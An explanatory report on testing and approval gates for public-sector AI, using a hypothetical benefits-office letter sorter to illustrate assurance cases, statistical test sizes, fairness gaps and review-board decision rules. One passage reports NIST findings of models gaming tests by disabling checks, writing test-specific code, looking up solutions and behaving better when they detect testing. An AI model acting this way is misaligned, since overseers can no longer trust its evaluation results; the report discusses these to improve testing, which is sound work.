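| Argument | A letter waits only if both the sorter and the evening skim miss it |
| Claim 1 | The sorter misses at most 5% of urgent letters, or 40 a year |
| Evidence for 1 | Results from the pilot, in which clerks read every letter |
| Claim 2 | The skim catches at least nine in ten of those 40 letters |
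| Evidence for 2 | A trial of the skim on letters that the sorter had missed |
| Claim 3 | Clerks skim every unflagged letter on every working day |
| Evidence for 3 | The staff rota |
| Doubt | Clerks may skip the skim when the post is heavy |

If all three claims hold, about four letters a year wait, which is well inside the limit. The doubt is about Claim 3, because a rota shows only that somebody planned the skim, not that anybody did it.

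The office can also use the argument to calculate how much the doubt matters. If clerks skip the skim on a share *d* of working days, the expected number of late letters is 4(1 − *d*) + 40*d*, or 4 + 36*d*. This is no more than ten if *d* is at most one sixth, which allows at most 41 missed days in a year of 250 working days. The limit is lower if clerks skip the busiest days, because more urgent letters arrive then. The office therefore needs a daily record of the skim as evidence, but it can allow for an occasional missed evening.

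Engineers use the word "defeater" for anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". The defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They reviewed 46 papers and found that teams usually record defeaters in an improvised way, if at all. They propose a card that records who raised the defeater, when, which version and part of the system it concerns, why it matters, what the team did about it and what risk remains.

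The card also records the arguments on both sides, including doubts that the team rejected. At the benefits office, for example, a clerk might ask during the pilot what happens in December, and the team might reply that it will hire temporary staff. A reviewer could then check a year later whether it did. Gohar and colleagues have tried the card on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

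### MITRE's process and the 2025 framework

Somebody has to find the doubts and gather the evidence before anyone can write the argument. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, has a process for this. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, divide it into four steps:

1. Discover what needs assurance, by studying the problem, the proposed system and its likely effects.
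2. Estimate the risks roughly and rank them.
3. Evaluate the important ones, usually with tests.
4. Manage them, then check the risk that remains.

The team repeats the steps until it reaches the level of assurance it wants. Along the way it writes an assurance plan, which describes the system and its risks, assigns the work, and sets out how staff will handle changes, incidents and monitoring after launch.

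MITRE tried the process on five systems. One was a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The two hazards that stood out early were that the robot could identify the wrong patient, which might lead to the wrong treatment, and that it could get lost and delay care. The team redesigned the software so that the robot would confuse two patients only if several unlikely, independent failures coincided. It also added a separate positioning system to check the robot's location. In the next round, the team identified 58 risks in the completed system, and tests in simulation and with human participants indicated that the team had adequately controlled them.

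The example shows the benefit of starting early, since the team could still change the robot's design. It provides less evidence about operation after launch, because the team wrote plans for monitoring and managing changes but did not carry them out in the pilot.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on this process and adds explicit claims and assurance cases. Kapusta also worked on the MITRE process, and most of the other authors were at CDAO. The top claim for every system is that, "while operating within its defined scope", the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In the first phase, the team breaks this claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs and who will review it. In the second, the team tests and improves the system and builds the assurance case. This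 phase ends only when the people named at the start accept the case for the top claim. In the third, the team monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

The scope wording would help the benefits office. If the office defines the scope as post that clerks skim every evening, then once the clerks stop skimming, the sorter is outside its scope and the accepted case no longer applies.

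The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so an office that adopted it would still have to decide whether ten late letters a year are tolerable. It also does not prescribe test methods or particular roles, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that teams need more detail before they can use it in practice.

### What an assurance case adds, and its cost

Completed forms can be accurate and still not support the decision to go live. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that an attacker could feed the robot's sensors a misleading image and make it move dangerously. The same could happen at the benefits office, where the model card could show 95% of urgent letters found, the register could list the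 skim as a control, and the tracker could be green in every row. A reviewer would have to notice on their own that the result depends on tired clerks in December. The assurance case records that dependence as Claim 3, next to weak evidence.

Keeping the argument current takes work. If the sorter's team releases a new version every two weeks, it has to check the evidence for Claim 1 up to 26 times a year. It may also need to repeat the trial behind Claim 2, because a new version misses different letters. Writing the case also takes time from several groups. MITRE's pilots required extensive communication between developers, AI experts and the people who would use the system or be accountable for it. These groups often used different terms and had different priorities.

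An assurance case can also mislead. A team that wants to launch can write a neat argument that lists only the doubts it has already answered. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation of defeaters makes it possible to game an audit and create false confidence. A plain form may be safer if it makes obvious a gap that a persuasive argument would hide.

For a tool that searches the staff handbook, the forms are enough. The letter sorter warrants a short assurance case for its one or two most important claims, such as the number of urgent letters left waiting, while the forms cover the rest. Somebody outside the project team should look for reasons to doubt the claims before the gate, and the clerks who do the evening skim are the first people to ask.

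## How much testing a gate needs

The sorter's assurance case includes the claim that it misses at most 5% of urgent letters. The claim rests on a test result, and the same result is much stronger evidence when it comes from 600 urgent letters than from 60. CDDO sets minimum scores for AI systems but no minimum number of test cases, so each team has to work that number out. For some of the benefits office's goals, it is larger than the number of urgent letters that arrive in a year.

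### The floors in the UK model

A floor is the lowest test score at which a system may pass a gate or stay in use. CDDO sets four floors for each risk tier.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases kept aside for testing | At least 70% | At least 85% | At least 92% | At least 95% |
| Gap in accuracy between protected groups | At most 15 points | At most 10 points | At most 5 points | At most 3 points |
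| Unsupported claims in the output | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | At most 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 98% |

The letter sorter is in R3. It writes no text, so the limit on unsupported claims would matter only if the office had it give a reason for each flag. When a letter is in an unfamiliar language, the sorter passes it to a clerk without ranking it, which is its nearest equivalent to a refusal.

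CDDO calls these figures "reference defaults" and doesn't explain how it arrived at them. It argues that departments most often fail by never launching anything, because nobody knows what "good enough" looks like, and that a common number settles the question. That is a fair argument for having a floor, but it would support 88% or 96% just as well as 92%.

A system can meet an accuracy floor and still miss many urgent cases. One example is DWP's tool for flagging urgent Universal Credit messages. Only 15.3% of its flags were correct in 2024, and about 1% of the messages in the development data were urgent. If that share also held in use, the tool labelled roughly 95.4% of all messages correctly, enough to meet R4, while missing one urgent message in five. At the same share, a tool that flagged nothing would have labelled about 99% of messages correctly.

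The office could instead work backwards from its limit of ten late urgent letters a year. If the evening skim catches nine in ten of the letters the sorter misses, the sorter can miss 100 of the 800 urgent letters, so its floor is 87.5% found. Without the skim, it can miss only ten, and the floor is 98.75%. The right floor therefore depends on what the clerks do, which a table of tiers can't take into account.

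Setting a floor higher than necessary wastes effort. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, 2026) argues that raising a model's accuracy from 85% to 95%, which happen to be the floors for R2 and R4, often takes ten times the effort. The paper did not measure this, but few people who have tuned a model would dispute that higher accuracy takes more effort.

The floors also depend on what counts as correct. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, has reached 90% accuracy, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That would pass in R2 and fail in R3, and the service's tier isn't stated. But the assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were just incomplete. With more lenient assessors,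 the same system could pass in R3. A chatbot could also score 100% on the refusal floor by refusing every request. The Chat team tracks the share of in-scope questions that get an answer, which is 88%, and CDDO's table would be better with a similar measure.

### Whether 94% is above 92%

Suppose the office tests the retrained sorter on 200 letters and it labels 188 correctly. That is 94%, above the 92% floor, but a different 200 letters would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation with a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the sorter's true accuracy. Here the range is about 90% to 96.5%. The true accuracy could easily be 91%, so the test does not show that the sorter meets the floor.

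If the office tests 2,000 letters and the sorter gets 1,880 right, the score is still 94%, but the interval now runs from 92.9% to 95%. The whole interval is above the 92% floor, so this test does show that the sorter meets it.

These intervals use Wilson's method. For a score *p* on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, the two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

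Many teams use the simpler formula *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is fine for thousands of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with 100 test questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the score were certain. The paper recommends Wilson's method or a Bayesian one. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the test data, does worse on small sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that with 15 cases, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time, against 96% for Wilson's.

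A gate can require the lower end of the interval, rather than the score itself, to reach the pass mark. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system with a reliability of 69.9% on a set of programming problems and a lower bound of 61.4%. The system passes a gate that requires 60% and fails one that requires 90%. It would also fail a gate that requires 65%, despite its score of 69.9%.

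CDDO asks for a confidence interval only in R4. If the office applied the stricter rule to the sorter anyway, the sorter would need to get 192 letters out of 200 correct, or 96%. A score of 94% would be enough with about 710 letters. A sorter whose true accuracy is 94% will score below 94% in about half of all tests, so a team that wants an 80% chance of passing should plan for about 1,340 letters.

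### When a test finds no misses

A random sample of 200 letters contains only about four urgent ones, so the office needs a separate test for misses. Say it collects 60 urgent letters and the sorter finds them all.

If the sorter's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* letters is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 60 letters, that chance is just under 5%. A perfect result on 60 letters is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to nearly 5%, or 39 missed letters a year. With no misses in 300 letters, the limit falls to 1%, or eight a year. For more than about 30 cases, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

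A single miss doesn't ruin the test, but the office then needs more letters to support the same claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Urgent letters needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% (40 a year) | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Misses at most 2% (16 a year) | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Misses at most 1% (8 a year) | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If urgent letters make up 2% of the post, 300 of them take about four and a half months to arrive. Old letters are quicker to collect, but caseworkers have to relabel them first.

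DWP's scanner for letters from vulnerable people "performed without failure" on its test set before the department started using it. The set contained at least 15 invented documents for each theme, such as financial hardship, and two real letters. No failures in 15 documents is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18% on that theme, and that limit applies only to invented documents. The department then reviewed the scanner's output by hand every day in a controlled live setting, which is a much better test if the reviewers also read letters the scanner had not flagged.

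The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into a harmful answer during its pilots, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, up to about six in every thousand such attempts might still succeed. The real figure could be higher, because the rule assumes that future attempts resemble past ones, and people who attack a system learn from their failures.

When a drug trial reports no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Likewise, somebody at the benefits office has to read the letters that the sorter marked routine, because otherwise "no misses" means only that nobody complained.

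The evening skim needs a test as well. Suppose clerks skim 40 urgent letters that the sorter missed, and catch 36. The interval for their success rate runs from 77% to 96%, so they might miss between two and nine of the 40 urgent letters the sorter misses in a year. Nine is still within the limit of ten, but the clerks could then skip the skim on only about six evenings a year, compared with 41 if they really catch nine in ten.

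### Gaps between groups

Comparing two groups takes more letters than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. The margin of error on a gap is about 1.96√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). If the sorter is about 93% accurate in both English and other languages, and the office tests 60 letters from each group, the margin is about 9 points, which is too wide to distinguish a fair sorter from one that breaks the 5-point limit. With 200 letters per group the margin is 5 points, so the office could show that the sorter meets the limit only if it observed no gap. If it observed a gap of 2 points, it would need about 560 letters per group.

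The more important goal, the share of urgent letters found, is even harder to test. For a sorter that finds 80% of them, as Version B does, a 5-point margin requires about 490 urgent letters in each group, but only 300 urgent English letters arrive in a year. Collecting 490 from the ordinary post would mean reading 49,000 English letters. A better sorter needs less testing, and for one that finds 95%, about 150 urgent letters in each group are enough.

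*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, calculates that a test with 500 patients per group has a 9% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap in error rates, and a test with 8,000 per group has a 73% chance. Few real tests are that large. None of the 78 groups in the paper's own benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

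In such small tests, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for an outside auditor, who assumes that the gap is within a tolerance until the data show otherwise. An auditor with too few letters will then usually find nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest that an organisation checking its own model may want to assume instead that the gap is too large until the data show that it isn't. A gate should use the second assumption, because under the first the team with the smallest test has the best chance of passing. CDDO doesn't specify which assumption to use.

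Some groups are too small for any test. In an example from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), 30% of people overall get a negative outcome, and in a group of ten at least six must get one before the difference is significant. In still smaller groups, no observed difference is large enough to be significant. If the office receives five letters a year in Tigrinya, a clerk should handle them, and the office should not claim to have tested the sorter on them.

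For larger languages, the office can save effort by testing the same letters in English and in translation, so that differences between letters don't affect the comparison. If the sorter gave different answers for one pair in ten, about 150 pairs would measure the gap to within 5 points, compared with 490 separate letters per group for Version B. However, translations test only whether the sorter can read the language, and people from another country may also describe an eviction differently.

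### Second and third attempts

Suppose the gate requires 184 correct letters out of 200, or 92%. A sorter whose true accuracy is 90% will pass by luck about one time in five. If the team may retest it up to twice after a failure, with 200 fresh letters each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about half.

Using the lower end of the interval largely solves this. The 90% sorter would get the required 192 letters right only about once in 700 attempts. But a good sorter, with a true accuracy of 94%, would pass a 200-letter test only one time in seven, and its team would reasonably ask for another try. The solution is a larger test, planned in advance, with every attempt recorded in the decision log.

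A gate that sends projects back for rework has to retest them after repair. This is legitimate, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the office expects up to three attempts, it can divide the permitted 5% risk of a wrong pass equally among them and require about 98.3% confidence at each one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes a related problem, "bio-creep", in which each new version passes a test showing that it is not much worse than the last, until the approved version is clearly worse than the original. If each fortnightly release of the sorter is allowed to lose one point of accuracy, five releases could take it from 96% to 91% in ten weeks. The paper proposes limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a window of successive versions. A limit over the system's whole life is too strict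 in most cases, and looking at one version at a time permits the creep.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria, such as factual accuracy and completeness, and a rule that each change should improve at least one without making the others worse. A small test can miss a decline, so a team that makes many small changes could appear to follow this rule each time while the declines add up. The benefits office can guard against this by comparing every release with the version that passed the gate, as well as with the previous release.

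Some systems also give different answers to the same input. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running each test case several times and counting it as a pass only if every run succeeds. If a system handles a particular letter correctly nine times in ten, it has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs, but is almost certain to succeed at least once. A team that reports the best of five runs therefore shows only that the system can handle the letter, when the tenant needs to know how reliably it will. The method also forbids dropping a failing case to make a release pass.

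### Tests that flatter the system

All these calculations assume that the test letters resemble the post. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases for AI must include all important kinds of input in proportion to how often they occur. For the sorter, that means matching the post's mix of handwriting, languages, bad scans and seasons. A proportionate sample has too few urgent letters, so the office should test those separately and weight the results afterwards.

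Making a biased test larger does not correct the bias. If the office tests 2,000 typed letters, it will get a very precise figure for typed letters only. DWP had 53,635 urgent messages for developing its message tool and set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which is enough to measure the share of urgent messages the tool finds to within a percentage point. But testing more messages labelled by key word would not show how the tool handles urgent messages that lack those words.

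Letters can also be less independent than they look. If an advice charity sent 40 of the 60 urgent letters on the same printed form, the sorter needed to learn only that form to find all 40. Bowyer and colleagues show that ordinary intervals are too narrow for grouped cases like these. The decision at a gate depends on a model's accuracy across the wider range of questions that its test set represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from accuracy on one particular set of questions.

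Test data can also leak into training. A system that has already seen the answers will score well without having learned to generalise. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that, partly for this reason, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. At the benefits office, a leak would probably be an accident. A tenant who writes three times about the same eviction may have two letters in the training data and the third in the test data. The office can prevent this by keeping each household's letters in the same set, and by testing on letters from later months than the training letters.

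Tuning on the test set has the same effect. DWP's scanner team used the same documents to adjust the scanner's confidence thresholds and to measure its performance, which makes a result without failures less surprising. The sorter's team would gradually end up doing the same if it tested 26 releases a year on one unchanging set of old letters and corrected whatever failed. Somebody outside the team should keep a second set, show the team only the scores, and replace the letters from time to time.

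More capable systems can exploit the test itself. NIST has found models looking up the solutions to cybersecurity exercises online, which it calls "solution contamination". It has also found models passing coding tests by switching off the checks or writing code that worked only for the test, which it calls "grader gaming". A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. A simple letter classifier can do none of this, but an AI agent that reads the post, searches case files and drafts replies might. Testers should read records of what the agent did as well as its scores, and mix test letters into the real post so that nothing marks them as tests.

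People behave differently in tests too. Clerks who know someone is timing and checking their skim will read more carefully than they do on a busy evening in December. The office would get a more accurate figure by slipping a few urgent letters into the unflagged pile on ordinary days. The clerks would agree to this practice in advance but wouldn't know the dates.

### The UK cross-government testing framework

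British teams have a shared guide to planning such tests, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025). Testers from several departments started it at a workshop in March 2025 and published a beta version that June, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). The guide has seven phases, each with example outputs. It uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including scanners and screens, and "evaluation" for checks on the model.

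| Phase | What the team should have at the end | For the sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | A risk register, an impact assessment, target scores | The goal of finding 80% of urgent letters in each language group |
| Data collection and preparation | Error rates, measures of imbalance, a list of situations covered, a data factsheet | The caseworkers' corrections to the old labels |
| Model development and training | Scores on data kept out of training, comparisons between groups, model documentation | A check that the sorter has not just memorised its letters |
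| Validation and verification | Results for each quality, users' feedback, counts of defects, a go/no-go recommendation | The tests of misses, false alarms and gaps |
| Operational readiness | A manual override, an emergency stop, a measured time to shut down | A rehearsed return to sorting by hand |
| Deployment | A short end-to-end test in the live system, a completed checklist, a record of approval | A trial letter that travels from scanner to clerk |
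| Monitoring | Measures of drift, incident reports, repeated tests, a plan for retirement | The share of urgent letters found, measured again each quarter |

The framework treats 99% accuracy on the training data and 85% on other data as a warning sign that the model has memorised the training data. The recommendation to the people who decide whether to deploy can be go, no-go or conditional.

Nine testing modules cover topics from input data and fairness to resistance to attack, and a team chooses among them according to risk. Metamorphic testing would suit the office particularly well. A tester makes a small change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as altering the brightness of an image by 5%, and checks that the answer stays the same. The office could rescan thousands of letters slightly darker and count how many rankings change. This takes little work because nobody has to label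 the letters first, but a sorter that is consistently wrong will pass the test.

The framework describes itself as a living tool, not a rigid standard, and leaves the size of each test to the team. It suggests reporting results in the form "with X% confidence, performance >= threshold", which is the right form. But many of its sample results give neither the number of cases nor an interval. In one, a model misses 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another. A team would need about 310 actual cases in each group to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

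The benefits office could add four fields to its template: how many cases of each kind it tested, the interval, how many attempts the team made, and whether the sorter had seen any of the letters before. During the planning phase, it should fill in how many urgent letters it plans to test. If a team discovers only a week before the gate that it needs 300, it will not have time to collect them and will ask the reviewers to accept 60.

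## How reviewers decide whether a project moves on

Suppose the benefits office planned its tests in time and reaches the gate before live operation with results on 300 urgent letters, a risk register and a short assurance case. Reviewers have to turn these into one decision. Two boards could decide differently on the same evidence because they combine the answers differently or because one has no power to refuse.

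### From the papers to the record

Western Australian (WA) agencies assess their own AI projects and send the state's AI Advisory Board those that have a mid-range or higher residual risk, cost more than $5 million or receive money from a particular state fund. For the meeting on 1 December 2026, self-assessments were due on 27 October and supporting documents a week later, according to the WA Government's *Western Australian Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board*. The documents include a detailed risk assessment, the business case and a privacy assessment. If a team releases a new version after the deadline, it should tell the board what has changed.

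Members read the papers in advance and prepare questions. CDDO suggests asking what happens when the AI's output is wrong, and where "meaningful human control" takes place. Some questions need a particular person to answer them. The assessment form of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has a section where a qualified legal adviser must state whether they are satisfied that the project meets legal requirements, and add their name, position and the date. In *11. Internal review and next steps*, DTA also asks for a table of every medium or high risk and every question in the main sections that the team answered with "no", so reviewers can start with the problems without searching a long form for them.

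The reviewers then rate the answers, decide, and attach any conditions. Under the Office of Digital Government's *Terms of Reference* (2024), WA's board can endorse a project "in principle", recommend ways to reduce the remaining risks and ask the team to report back. If the sorter is approved on condition that the evening skim continues, the condition should specify what happens if the skim stops. For example, the office could have to go back to reading every letter in full if clerks miss three evenings in a month. Otherwise, the skim can lapse without anyone having to act.

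The last step is to record the decision in writing. In Western Australia, according to WA Government, a letter with the board's recommendations goes to the agency's chief executive and the executive responsible for AI. Because the chief executive has also read the letter, the project team can't easily ignore it. The benefits office's decision log should also note which release the reviewers saw and any disagreement among them. WA's board endorses projects by consensus, so without such a note nobody would later know that a member had doubts.

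### Scoring the answers

CDDO grades answers from 1 to 4. Here is how four teams might answer "What happens when the sorter misses an urgent letter?"

| Score | What the answer contains | Example for the sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An assertion only | "Clerks will catch it." |
| 2 | Some evidence | "We tried out an evening skim and have the results." |
| 3 | Evidence linked to a risk | "The sorter misses about 40 urgent letters a year, most of them handwritten. Clerks caught 36 of 40 such letters in our trial." |
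| 4 | Evidence, a control, an owner and learning | The same figures, followed by: "The head of the post room runs the skim and records it daily. Clerks overlooked faint handwriting, so we now rescan faint letters. We will revise the skim whenever a letter gets past it." |

The scale measures how well a team understands and manages its system, not how good the system is. A team whose sorter misses half the urgent letters could still score 4 if it reports the failure, adds a control and names an owner. Reviewers therefore need to set a minimum standard for test results as well as score the answers. They should also check the evidence behind a few answers, since a fluent writer can produce the last answer in the table without running a trial.

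### Averages and weakest answers

CDDO gives no pass mark for these scores and no rule for combining them. Suppose the board asks the sorter's team four questions and sets a pass mark of 3. The team scores 4 each for its test results, privacy and its plan to switch back to sorting by hand, but 1 for what happens to missed letters. The average is 3.25, so the sorter passes if the board averages the scores and fails if every score has to reach 3.

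| Rule | Scores 4, 4, 4, 1 | Scores 3, 3, 3, 3 | Scores 4, 4, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every score is at least 3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The average is at least 3 and no score is below 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The average is at least 3 and the last score is at least 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If reviewers average the scores, excellent privacy paperwork can make up for having no plan for missed letters, but it doesn't help a tenant whose eviction notice is at the bottom of the pile. One low score also lowers the average less as the list of questions grows. A team that scored 4 on all 142 questions that apply to a high-risk sorter, except the one about missed letters, would still average 3.98.

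The minimum rule avoids this but can stop a good project over a trivial gap, such as a missing date in a data sheet. The last rule in the table is a reasonable compromise. It follows the distinction in product development between criteria a project must meet and those it should meet. The office could require a 3 on a few questions where failure would hurt somebody, and use the average for the others. It has to choose which questions require a 3 before it sees the scores.

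The wording of a decision rule can matter as much as the scores. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) tested a public code sample from Amazon's cloud business that ranks possible AI projects. One invented project got a composite score of 4.4 and the top score for readiness, but also the worst possible risk score, 25 out of 25. The code returned "conditional go" because it rejects a project only when all three of its conditions for rejection hold. According to the documentation, any one of them is enough, which would have made the project a "no go". A board should try its rule on a few invented projects, including one it would obviously refuse, before using it on a real one.

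### Failed or not yet shown

In Srivastava's own framework, reviewers judge a use of AI together with its proposed scope, including how many cases it handles, how much it may do without approval and how closely people check it. They make three decisions: what the system may do in a pilot, whether the pilot is worth its cost, and whether the system may expand. To expand, the system must pass separate tests of risk and value, and a high score on one can't make up for failing the other.

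Each test can end in a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence. If the clerks try the evening skim on 59 urgent letters that the sorter missed and catch none, the skim has failed and the office needs a different control. If they catch all 59 during a quiet pilot, but the office wants to launch with half the staff, the evidence is insufficient because it comes from different conditions. A board that confuses these two results could make the office abandon a skim that works or let it keep testing one that doesn't.

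The framework's worked example is a system that handles refunds. The expected yearly loss is *Nq*(1 − *d*)*l*, where *N* is the number of refunds a year, *q* the share that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that staff catch in time, and *l* the loss from each one they miss. In the example, 1% of refunds are unsafe, each one missed costs $200, and the company accepts a loss of $300,000 a year. At the pilot's 300 refunds a day, the loss would be $219,000 even if nobody checked anything, so the pilot would have passed without showing whether the checks could cope with the full volume. At the full 1,644 a day, staff would have to catch 75% of unsafe refunds to keep the loss within the limit. They can review only 600 refunds a day and spot 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they catch 31%, and the expected loss is about $828,000.

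The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose the sorter misses 40 urgent letters a year and clerks catch nine in ten of those they skim. If half the staff leave and the rest can skim only half the pile, they will catch 18 of the 40. The other 22 will wait, which exceeds the office's limit of ten.

Srivastava also puts the possible decisions in order. Reviewers go down the list and stop at the first description that fits.

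| Situation | Decision | Example for the sorter |
|---|---|---|
| A rule prohibits the proposed action | Blocked | The office has no lawful basis for using the letters |
| The proposal contradicts itself or triggers a veto | Redesign | The plan relies on a skim but includes no clerks to do it |
| Information about the proposal is missing | Defer | Nobody has stated how many letters the sorter will handle |
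| The evidence of value is contradictory | Extend the pilot | Urgent letters move faster in one district and slower in another |
| The value test fails | Redesign or stop | A simple word search finds just as many urgent letters |
| The risk test fails | Redesign | Too many urgent letters wait, even with the skim |
| Both tests pass | Scale | The sorter goes live |
| Anything else | Extend the pilot | The trial of the skim was too small |

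Under Srivastava's order, a project that fits none of the other descriptions stays in its pilot, whereas under Cooper and Zhao's "conditional Go" the default is to move on. Srivastava's order is safer for a benefits office, but reviewers who follow it will rarely stop a project, because one that fails on risk alone always goes back for redesign and a team may extend its pilot any number of times. The office should limit extensions, for example to two.

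Even a written rule can let the wrong projects through. An independent review of an earlier version of Srivastava's software found three cases in which it had wrongly returned "scale":

1. A team stated that its checks caught every unsafe refund but supplied no evidence.
2. Reviewers had caught none of 59 test cases, but the software used the team's planning assumption instead of the result.
3. A team used results from 300 refunds a day to justify 1,644 a day. The software credited the reviewers with the same success rate at the higher volume, although the team's record included a reduction factor for another purpose and did not address this rate at all.

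The corrected version extends the pilot in the first and third cases and requires a redesign in the second. It assumes a control achieves only what live tests support at the proposed scope, using the cautious end of the statistical range. People make these mistakes too, as when a board might accept a staff rota as proof that clerks do the skim, trust an experienced manager over a bad trial, or assume that July's results will hold in December.

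The paper reports that the corrected version returns "scale" for a design in which staff approve every refund, up to 600 a day, because the value test leaves out their pay. On the example's own costs, this design would lose $21,900 a year. All the projects in the demonstration are invented, and the thresholds are provisional. The 279 software tests show that the program follows its rules, but nobody has yet shown that the rules suit a real organisation.

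### A prototype for outside reviewers

Srivastava's framework assumes that somebody has already collected reliable answers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how people outside the project team could collect them. Its prototype has a chart of who should be responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a maturity matrix and a report template. The roles range from senior leaders to the people a system affects, so a reviewer of the sorter would interview the head of the benefits office, the developers, a clerk and either a tenant or an advice charity.

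The maturity matrix covers 41 topics across a system's life, such as whether the team considered alternatives and how it would respond to harm. Reviewers rate each topic from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading), once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. For example, a team may have held many meetings with clerks (process) without changing anything in response (outcome). Reviewers then fill in DSSG's *AI Assurance Report* template with the people they interviewed, the documents they saw, their opinion, and the steps they recommend to bring each weak topic up to the next level.

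The weakest topic decides the grade for its stage, and the weakest stage decides the grade for the system. With 82 ratings, this rule is very strict. Suppose reviewers of a sound system mistakenly give the lowest rating 2% of the time. The chance that they make no such mistake is 0.98⁸², or about 19%, so about four in five sound systems would fall below the baseline. Kim and colleagues weight all the topics equally, so a gap in the documentation counts as much as having no plan for harm.

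The prototype also has a useful grade, "inadequate access", for when reviewers can't see enough to judge. But this grade takes precedence over the one for a system that falls below the baseline, so a team with bad data practices could refuse to show its code and receive "inadequate access" as its overall grade. The report also includes a grade for each stage, so a careful reader would still find the failure. Srivastava's risk test handles this better because a proven failure counts even when other evidence is missing.

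Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems, interviewing four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They learned that the company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the people who would use it, and its designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed it. One prospective user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but had no way to find out.

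A test report would miss problems like these. But the trial was small, and it covered only half the method because the researchers did not collect the data, test results or documents needed to rate outcomes. They also interviewed nobody who had applied for housing help. Both reviews looked back at earlier work, so they could not show whether the method improves a system. Six experts from the researchers' networks thought the method sound overall, though one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to an outside review. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped fund the research.

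### Who can refuse

Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the project team as a third party, but their report template includes a declaration that the reviewers are independent of the whole organisation. The difference matters at the benefits office, where an official from the finance department is outside the sorter's team but may have a budget that depends on halving the post room staff. WA's board requires members with such conflicts to declare them, leave the discussion and, unless the chair decides otherwise, abstain from voting. In February 2025, five of its seven members came from outside government.

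Independent reviewers may still be unable to stop a project. The Office of Digital Government says the WA board's decisions "are not binding and cannot prevent the progress of an AI project". A project can continue while the board reviews it, and the board normally meets only once a quarter. If the sorter went live the day after a meeting, it could handle about 10,000 letters before the board next discussed it. The board can refer a project to a council of senior officials, and the minister receives a quarterly briefing on the board's decisions, but members need the chair's agreement to make their views public.

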